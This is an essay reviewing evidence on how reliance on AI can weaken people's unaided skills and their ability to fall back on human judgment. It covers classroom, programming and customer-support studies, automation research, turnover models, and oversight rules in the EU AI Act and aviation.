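In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, during study sessions that reviewed mathematics already covered in class. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A second used a version that drew on input from teachers and was designed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. The sessions made up about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

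| Group | Practice, compared with controls | Exam without AI, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guided tutor | 127% better | about the same |

These are relative differences. A pupil who would otherwise have scored 60 on the exam would score about 50 after using the ordinary chatbot.

The guided tutor produced a large reliance gap but no unaided shortfall. Pupils who used it did more than twice as well as the controls in practice, but no better or worse in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought these pupils were learning far more than their classmates.

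It is harder to tell which feature of the guided tutor prevented the harm. The tutor gave hints, but it also had help from teachers, so better explanations may have prevented the harm. Pupils who used it were no better at working alone than pupils who used a textbook. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which pupils learned more from an AI tutor built on good teaching practice than from active lessons in class.

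Calculators have not generally harmed pupils' unaided arithmetic, but the ordinary chatbot could solve the whole problem for them. Maier and colleagues point out that most pupils' conversations with it included at least one request for a solution.

A longer study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 pupils in China, aged roughly 12 to 18, for 30 months. Pupils began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in results between those who had started and those who had not. After starting, pupils scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in two entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

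If AI caused those losses, the 6 points Liu found after fifteen minutes may greatly understate the effect of years of use. But these pupils were not assigned to use AI. The comparison removes fixed differences between pupils, but not changes in motivation. A pupil who is losing interest in school may start using AI to finish homework, and would have done worse in exams anyway. Even if AI did cause the losses, they would mainly reflect a failure to learn new material, since pupils keep meeting new material throughout those years.

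### Programmers learning a new library

Professionals can also miss a chance to learn when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant able to write both programs in full, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

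The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

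Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group never acquired the skill, rather than losing it. The largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI made a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to find faults this way, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

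The researchers watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted most of them by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used AI | Number of people | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
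| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. The 86% comes from only two people. People who had the assistant write everything saved a few minutes but learned much less. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

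But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that random assignment establishes only the average effect of AI, and that the comparison between ways of using it is descriptive. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored the lowest, which suggests that some were struggling from the start. Strong programmers may ask about concepts because that is all they need to know.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding programmers who would work without AI. In an early trial, 35% of participants broke the rules by using it, and in another trial with stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers switched recruitment services and used screen recordings to check whether participants were using AI. Experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because some people in the control group will have used it too.

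### Software that writes the whole program

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents, which edit a user's program directly, to harm learning more than the chat assistant they tested. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot by asking 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. The chatbot could not see the student's code and gave only short, generic examples, so students using it still had to write or adapt code themselves.

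Students with the agent produced more accurate programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. Students then had to add features to their programs with only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started with better programs, but they did worse when compared with students whose first programs were equally good.

That last comparison is biased against the agent, because a student who matched an agent user's program with much less help was probably already a better programmer. The agent users' lower scores on the questions are stronger evidence. But the researchers had not told students about the questions in advance, so those with the agent had little reason to study code that already worked. And since both groups used AI, the experiment can't show how either would compare with students who used no AI.

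### Making help cost something

If the harm comes from missed practice, a small charge for help might reduce it by encouraging people to try harder first. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested this with logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order. The researchers randomly assigned the 124 participants to have no help, cheap help or more expensive help during the middle phase, and also compared people who did and didn't ask for help. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and took 1.5 or 2.7 cents from the participant's bonus.

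| Group | Average requests | Improvement, in correct objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | none | 1.95 | 92 |
| More expensive help | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

People with cheap help improved about a third less than people with none, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. All three groups ended up about equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed, as people who had received cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had received none.

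After the researchers adjusted for starting ability, the share of time people spent working before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. An extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and about 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. This fits the idea that people learn from trying a problem before they see the answer. However, people chose how long to try, and those who persisted may have been more interested in the puzzles.

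### Telling people how they use AI

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues ran an experiment with 704 people in Britain, similar to Liu's. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then did six new ones alone. The AI assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. Before they started, participants learned that the test would measure how well they worked without AI.

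People who had practised with this assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so Maier and colleagues found no evidence that access to AI was harmful in itself. Only 39% of those with the plain assistant asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu's AI users said they used it mainly to get answers.

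The result doesn't really contradict Liu's, because a comparison with fewer than 300 people could have missed a shortfall of 6 points. But it suggests that a small design choice matters. If the assistant starts with guidance, people have to decide to skip the practice, and many don't skip it.

Some participants also received feedback after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It did not tell them to use AI less. Other participants earned 1 point instead of 10 for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for the complete solution. Another group had both the feedback and this scoring rule.

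| Practice condition | Share of practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Overall, the groups with feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, and the AI groups without it solved about 60%. This result is promising but uncertain, because the researchers used a one-sided test, having predicted an improvement, and the usual margin of error just includes no effect. Feedback also brought people only to about the level of those who had practised without AI, so it may only prevent missed practice.

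The feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit. About the same number of people asked for at least one answer with or without feedback. But after asking for one answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with it.

The points did not clearly help. They made people use the assistant less overall but did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers. People may also have avoided useful hints, even though hints were free. A higher price looked more useful in the puzzle experiment, where people offered expensive help were later faster than those offered cheap help, and about equally accurate. This may be because every request there gave away part of the solution, so people who asked less often did more of the puzzle themselves.

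### Customer-support workers during outages

The best evidence that people can learn from AI and keep what they learn comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read customer chats and suggested replies, which workers could use, change or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

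Sometimes the system failed and gave no suggestions. During these outages, workers who had been using it still performed better than they had before AI, though not as well as they did with it. Those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely kept more of their gain. Because workers didn't choose when the system failed, the outages are a fairly good natural test of unaided performance.

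The evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. Support workers improve with experience whether or not they have AI, so the estimate of the lasting gain depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of AI from that of experience. People who followed the suggestions closely may also have been keener to learn. Outages are too brief to show whether the gain would survive a year without the assistant. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that relying on AI always leaves people worse at working alone.

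The results may differ from Liu's because of what the AI showed its users. The support assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the company's best workers. A new worker could see how an expert would ask about a fault or calm an angry customer, try it, and find out how the customer responded. They could then use it again with the next customer who had the same fault.

People learn much less from a bare answer. One of Liu's test problems was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The answer, 11/20, doesn't show how to find a common denominator and doesn't help with the next problem. In Krakauer's terms, the support assistant is more transparent, because its users can reproduce in their own heads more of what it does.

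But seeing expert work is not enough to learn from it. Programmers who had AI write all their code were also shown how an expert would write a Trio program, yet they scored only 39% on the quiz. They had been told to work as fast as possible and had little reason to study the code. Support workers had to fit each suggestion to a live conversation. They also used the assistant on similar problems day after day for months, so repetition may explain as much of their learning as the expert advice does. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some workers only the recommended action and others the reasoning behind it, then comparing how they perform during outages.

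### Experts, long use and recovery

None of these experiments tested experts who had handed a familiar task to AI for years. Fan observes that controlled studies of learning mostly cover students and novices, and do not follow people's everyday use of AI over long periods. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were experienced but new to Trio. The Chinese study covers years, but its subjects were pupils who were still learning. These results therefore apply better to a trainee who starts work with AI than to a doctor or programmer with twenty years of experience.

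The experiments also ended too soon to measure recovery, so none of them shows how much of the shortfall would last. Liu's participants took their test immediately after losing the chatbot, and the researchers did not test them again. The participants might have caught up after another ten problems or a night's sleep. Bastani's pupils took a real exam, but the researchers did not report reteaching those who had fallen behind and retesting them.

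For short tasks, it would not be difficult to measure whether former AI users catch up. After the first test, researchers could give both groups the same new problems to solve alone, then test them again. If the former AI users caught up after about as much practice as they had missed, the chatbot had only delayed their learning. If they were still behind, it might have left them with bad habits or less willingness to try. For experienced workers, researchers would also need a record of how well each person did the job before they had AI.

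## Can a human-AI team fall back on human judgment after years of use?

A team may be unable to fall back on human judgment even if none of its members has lost skill. The skilled people may have left, the workload may have grown too large for people to handle unaided, or the staff may not want to work without AI. Researchers have barely begun to measure any of this. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from mathematical models.

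### The work that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operators, who then spend most of their time watching the automatic controls and take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over demands the most skill, but the operators no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice.

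Bainbridge thought that years of watching an automated plant could turn an experienced operator back into something like a beginner. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who is out of practice also struggles to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

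People who take over a plant from automatic controls may struggle even if they still know how to run it, because they don't know what state it is in. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge also noticed that the people watching the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand. The plants relied on those skills, which later operators would never have a chance to learn. An organisation could therefore test its fallback soon after automating, find that it worked well, and lose it as the experienced operators retired.

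Her paper draws on a range of earlier studies but doesn't measure how much worse people perform after years of watching. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology. Systems had become faster and more reliable, but the problems she described remained.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A system with a low degree of automation might only gather or analyse information, while one with a high degree also chooses an action and carries it out.

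| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

People with more automation therefore tended to perform better while it worked and worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations are based on rankings, so they show the direction of the effect but not how much worse people performed.

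The harm looked greatest when a system chose the action as well as analysing information. In those cases the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks for a short time, so they had hardly had time to lose a skill. They probably did worse because they had stopped following the task closely.

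A later experiment found a similar effect on speed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the system automatically moved aircraft out of each other's way, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might collide. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, and the students who had only highlighting resolved those missed conflicts faster.

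Professionals may cope better when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a realistic simulator. More automation made the crews more aware of the situation and did not measurably harm their handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems are too unpredictable for anyone to predict performance in them from experiments on simple ones.

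Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the crews never had to manage without their aid. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The study measured awareness by asking crews which readings mattered, not what those readings currently were. With only eight crews in each condition, it could also have missed a real difference. The crews reported feeling more out of touch when the software did more.

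The reply is right about what failed. The nuclear study suggests that experts can handle a fault well while their aid is working. That is reassuring for everyday supervision, but it doesn't test whether they could manage without the aid. Wickens and colleagues also accept that their effect remains unproven in complex real work. Neither side studied crews who had used the software for years.

### When skilled people leave

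Suppose an organisation has 100 reviewers who decide whether insurance claims are valid. The numbers in this example are invented. Each reviewer is right 90% of the time without AI and never loses that skill. The organisation then introduces AI. Every year 15% of the staff leave, and their replacements, who train only with AI, are right 60% of the time without it.

If old and new staff are equally likely to leave, the team's average unaided accuracy after *t* years, as a percentage, is

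60 + 30 × 0.85^*t*

| Years since AI arrived | Original reviewers left | Average unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 85 | 86% |
| 3 | 61 | 78% |
| 5 | 44 | 73% |
| 10 | 20 | 66% |

After five years, the team makes 27 errors per 100 cases, up from 10, although nobody has forgotten anything. The extra errors come from replacements who never acquired the skill, so a study that followed only the original reviewers would find no loss. Experiments on novices who learn with AI suggest that replacements would have this problem, but they don't show whether the 60% figure is realistic.

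The result depends on who leaves. In many workplaces new staff leave soonest, so the original reviewers would stay longer. If they are close to retirement, the team would lose them faster. Replacements might also pick up some skill at working without the AI from colleagues or from checking the AI's mistakes.

Turnover also makes recovery slower, because the replacements would be learning the skill for the first time, not relearning it. After five years, 44 experienced reviewers could teach the 56 others, but after ten, 20 would have to teach 80. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms that replace people with AI can keep up their output while losing the ability to recover from failures and train successors.

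Some practitioners think organisations are already losing the human judgment they would need to fall back on. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one participant described junior developers who accept AI suggestions without the experience to judge them, and another spoke of "systemic knowledge loss". These are impressions from a few people, and nobody measured what their organisations could do without AI.

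*AI Debris* (2026) argues that organisations often expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system, but may find that they lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own judgment.

### When there is too much work

A team can also have the right skills but too few people to manage its workload without AI. Suppose each of the team's 100 reviewers handles 100 cases a day with AI and 20 without it. The team normally handles 10,000 cases a day but could handle only 2,000 unaided, so it would need another 400 reviewers to keep up.

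A five-day outage would leave 40,000 cases unfinished. Even if the team could handle 11,000 cases a day once the AI returned, clearing the backlog would take 40 working days. The harm would depend on the work. If only a fifth of the cases are urgent and the reviewers can tell which ones, the organisation could get through a short outage with little harm.

Turnover and case volume mean the organisation must choose between speed and accuracy. After five years, the whole team could handle 2,000 cases a day unaided, getting 1,464 right and 536 wrong. If only the 44 original reviewers did the work, they would handle 880 cases a day, getting 792 right and 88 wrong. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer to leave more cases undecided.

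Overwork could make the results even worse. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, when people reported a heavier workload or more fatigue than they usually did, they resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed. Reviewers facing a backlog of 40,000 cases might be less accurate than they were on a quiet day.

### When people don't want to work without AI

Some people who can work without AI prefer not to. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. The 57 developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

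In surveys by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if METR did not allow AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had probably learned to program without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Wanting to save that time is sensible and doesn't show that the developer had lost any skill.

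Lower pay may explain some of the reluctance, since METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in its earlier study. METR thinks the main reason, though, was that developers expected AI to save them more time. Declining to join an experiment is different from refusing to work in an emergency. The results suggest that experienced people may dislike working unaided, but they don't show how many would refuse if their employer needed them to.

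Reluctance to work unaided still matters for fallback, because people who avoid such work don't practise it. They may also delay switching off an AI system they have begun to distrust if a two-hour job would then take twenty hours.

But workers don't always prefer automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills. Watching a machine is dull, and running the plant let the operators use and keep a skill they were proud of. Developers who use AI, by contrast, still have plenty to do and may find that it removes the dull parts.

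### Models of long-term adaptation

A firm may have reasons to let its workers' skills erode even when it sees this happening. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) modelled a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Giving people more of the work preserves skills the firm may need later but lowers output today, so the firm has to decide how much output to give up.

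The model separates improvements in AI capability, which is how well the AI performs when it works, from improvements in reliability, which is how often it works. A more reliable AI gives the firm less reason to pay for human fallback. But workers in the model learn best from a system that occasionally fails, so the firm may involve them most when reliability is intermediate.

The decision is harder because workers can take their skills to another employer. If workers care little about which firm will teach them more, firms invest less in skills than they would if nobody could leave. If workers care a lot, firms may compete for them by offering more practice, but may then favour their most skilled workers, although the least skilled have the most to learn.

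Singh and colleagues also describe a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker who plans ahead can still rationally choose a level of AI use that leads to long-term skill loss. These models explain why a firm might let its human fallback weaken. Their results rest on assumptions about firms and workers, so they don't show how often this happens.

Another model covers human reasoning in general. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, track fluid intelligence (*X*), meaning the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence (*Y*), meaning accumulated knowledge and skills. Both use a scale like that of IQ tests, on which 100 is average. Without AI, they change each year at the rates

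change in *X* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

change in *Y* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*

Reasoning helps people gain knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. The negative terms reduce each ability when it gets too high. Left alone, *X* settles at about 88 and *Y* at about 105, close to the values the researchers give for an ageing adult.

AI changes the four numbers that multiply *X* and *Y*. Each changes by *ωH*, where *ω* is the largest possible change and may be positive or negative. *H* rises from 0 towards 1 as AI becomes more capable relative to people:

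*H* = *R*⁴ ÷ (*R*⁴ + 1)

Here *R* is AI capability divided by a combined measure of *X* and *Y*. AI capability quickly approaches a ceiling of *K* + 0.22*X* + 0.31*Y*, where *K* is the part that doesn't depend on human ability.

The signs of the *ω* values largely determine whether people gain or lose. Suppose AI increases the downward pull on reasoning by up to a fraction *n* of its normal strength, and how much reasoning adds to knowledge by up to a fraction *p*. If *p* is smaller than *n*, both abilities decline. If *p* is between *n* and 1.89*n*, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. If *p* is above 1.89*n*, both rise.

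The decline is more severe if AI mainly weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. When *ω* is −1.5 times that contribution's normal size, the stable level of ability disappears once *K* reaches about 12, and both abilities keep falling until they leave the range the model represents. If AI weakens only this contribution, such a collapse requires *ω* to be at least 1.23 times the normal contribution in magnitude. At full strength, AI would then make reasoning reduce a person's knowledge, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI gives people less practice.

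Even this collapse is irreversible only while the AI remains. If AI capability is set to zero, the original equations apply again and both abilities return to their old levels. But with the paper's numbers, the slowest part of the recovery would take about 14 years to close half the gap, which is too long for an organisation whose AI suddenly failed.

That timescale comes from an illustration of normal ageing, and people usually relearn specific skills much faster. The researchers tried different *ω* values instead of estimating them from people who use AI, and they call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question." Their model doesn't distinguish between individual people or professions, so it can't represent staff turnover. The model shows that lasting decline is mathematically possible under certain assumptions, but it isn't evidence that such decline is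 happening.

### If AI is far better than people

Being able to fall back on human judgment may matter less if AI greatly outperforms even well-practiced experts. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 very hard medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues, so the gap in ordinary practice may be smaller. A hospital with such a system might do better to repair it quickly when it fails, or keep a second AI system in reserve, than to maintain doctors' ability to solve those cases alone.

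Margondai and colleagues think that as AI overtakes people on well-defined tasks, people should concentrate on defining tasks, checking results and overseeing the AI. This is a good argument against preserving every unaided skill. But a second AI system used as a backup may have the same fault as the first, or depend on the same data centre. People may also need to judge whether an AI system is still trustworthy in a particular case, and a high average score doesn't show that it is.

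The objection applies mainly to working without the AI. Working alone, checking an AI's answer and stopping the system are different tasks, and someone may be able to do one but not the others.

| Task | What a person has to be able to do | Could someone do it who couldn't do the whole job? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Tell whether an answer is good enough to use | Sometimes, if a correct answer is easy to recognise |
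| Stopping | Notice a reason to stop, and halt the system safely | Often, if halting is simple and does little harm |
| Working alone | Produce a good enough answer in the time available | No |

Anyone who can do arithmetic can check the solution to an equation by plugging it in, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. But a radiologist can't confirm that a scan is clear without knowing how to read it. Bainbridge thought that when a computer works faster and considers more factors than people can, they can't follow its decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

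If checking work requires the same expertise as doing it, AI use may weaken both. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) attributes to Lovett the circular problem that oversight depends on expertise that adopting AI undermines. This concern is consistent with the results for the programmers who learned a new library with AI, who fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code.

People with the expertise to check an AI's advice can still use that expertise badly. Singh and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The physicians may have rejected good advice or failed to use it. This result shows a difficulty in combining human and AI judgment rather than a loss of skill through long use.

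*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students and staff at a German university about checking AI answers. It had three rounds over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. They solved four mathematical problems, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the answer was correct and whether they could prove it. The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52% to 96% between the first and last rounds, and confidence in proving answers fell on the harder problems.

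On the most complex problem, only 48% of answers were right, about 35 percentage points below participants' confidence in their answers. Participants were less confident that they could prove an answer than that it was correct, which suggests they knew they were taking some answers on trust.

The study can't show that AI made anyone worse at checking. The researchers relied on people's own reports of whether they could prove answers, and did not ask them to write the proofs. Different people took part in different rounds, and there was no comparison group without AI. The accuracy figures may also mix different groups, since the figures for the three easier problems match fractions of 21 people and the figure for the hardest matches a fraction of 23. Hümmer and colleagues call the results exploratory.

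Stopping a system usually takes less expertise than replacing it, but someone has to notice that it needs stopping. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. She therefore wanted automatic alarms, and automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. People are too slow to handle faults that develop within seconds, however skilled they are.

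METR's developers are relevant here because people's willingness to work without AI also affects whether they stop an AI system. A supervisor may see good reason to halt the system but hesitate if the team can handle only a fifth of its work unaided. Stopping may also be dangerous when the work can't be paused, as when a crew is flying an aircraft. A bank, by contrast, can usually delay a loan decision for a day.

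The evidence on unaided work comes mainly from individuals, such as pilots flying without automation and doctors examining patients without AI. People may also do badly just after automation fails because they have lost track of the situation, according to the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. None of these studies tested a whole organisation at its normal workload. How much unaided skill an organisation needs also depends on how long it can safely stop work.

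## How should oversight be designed if unaided judgment can decay?

An organisation that plans to fall back on human judgment needs people who can still do the work, and the only way to check is to test them without the aid. The European Union's AI law doesn't require such tests. Aviation rules require some, mostly in simulators, but leave practice on ordinary flights to the airlines. Several measures could help people keep their skills, though there is little evidence on how well the measures work over years of use.

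### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers how a system is designed, so it applies to the company that develops it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it "in a safe state". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A second person can catch a colleague's mistake,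 but adds less protection if both learned the job with the same aid.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous.

Neither article requires anyone to test how well these people work without the system. A regulator could reasonably argue that someone who can't read a scan isn't competent to oversee software that reads scans. But Article 26 gives no measure of competence and doesn't require retesting by any date, so a hospital might assess a radiologist once and never again. Knowing about automation bias is also of limited use to someone who can no longer form an independent judgment to compare with the machine's.

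Lawmakers postponed both duties from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Developers can also keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, without new obligations, if its design doesn't change. Some medical software sold today could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

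The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they let the European Commission limit Article 14 for products that other EU laws regulate at least as strictly. They also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still support their staff in learning about AI, but don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of knowledge. Even the stricter duty would have done little to preserve a skill such as reading scans, because it was about understanding AI.

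Technical standards could still fill the gap. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets an official European standard. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. A later standard on oversight could specify who should take an unaided test and how often.

### How aviation compares

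Pilots must show that they have flown recently, but not necessarily without automation. The US federal regulation *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR) requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, either in flight or in a simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* (eCFR), which covers smaller commercial operators, requires the captain to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", which rules out counting a colleague's landings.

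A European rule similarly requires three takeoffs, approaches and landings in 90 days, as quoted in *90 days recent experience*, a thread on a pilots' forum (Bobermo, 2020). When the COVID-19 pandemic grounded many pilots, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance that let countries relax this requirement for up to eight months if they assessed the risks (EASA, 2020). Regulators thus loosened the rule when pilots were getting unusually little practice, because airlines would otherwise have run short of qualified crews.

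Training rules are stricter about manual skill. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists manoeuvres that airline pilots must fly by hand in training. These include recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

In the rest of its document, the FAA advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, and practise with different combinations of automation switched off. It also warns that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill. One test it suggests is a landing approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

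EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 2025) is more cautious. It encourages airlines to consider including manual flying in their training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. The agency wants airlines to assess carefully when this is suitable, given the weather, traffic and workload. It decided that the safety concern did not justify a mandatory directive, so European airlines can keep very different policies, from using full automation except at takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible.

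Monitoring can discourage voluntary practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a talk by Sunjoo Advani, a consultant who surveyed just over 20 airlines. Some respondents said pilots avoided flying by hand because airlines monitor flight data, and an imprecise approach might make them look bad. Less experienced pilots also tended to practise less. The survey is small and its respondents were managers, but it suggests a conflict in the European advice, which recommends using the same kind of data to check whether manual flying is safe. An airline could reduce the conflict by promising not to use data from practice flights to discipline pilots.

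ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) reports a survey of 5,650 respondents, whose overall view was that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. The survey collected opinions rather than measuring skill loss, but it suggests that many in the industry would accept stronger rules.

### Regular work without the aid

Pilots who fly part of a trip by hand are practising on the job, and other professions could do the same by switching the aid off for some of their work. This should slow skill decay, since people in Tatel's data lost accuracy more slowly when they had some chance to perform a task. How much practice is enough is less clear. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

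The amount of unaided work may not matter most. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did almost half of their procedures without AI, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors may need feedback on what they missed, or a reason to concentrate, as well as time without the software.

People also need to practise the right part of the job, which for Casner's pilots was navigating more than steering. For a claims reviewer, that might be deciding which documents to request, not just approving or rejecting a file the AI has already organised.

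Even when unaided work is much slower, it can reduce output only modestly if people do little of it. In the invented team of 100 insurance reviewers, each person handles 100 cases a day with AI and 20 without it. The table compares three ways to keep up their skills, assuming 20 working days a month. In the second, reviewers decide each case themselves, then spend the usual time checking their decision against the AI's.

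| Arrangement | Unaided decisions per reviewer each month | Cases the team handles each day |
|---|---|---|
| AI for every case | 0 | 10,000 |
| One day a month without AI | 20 | 9,600 |
| One case in 20 decided before seeing the AI's answer | 80 | 8,000 |
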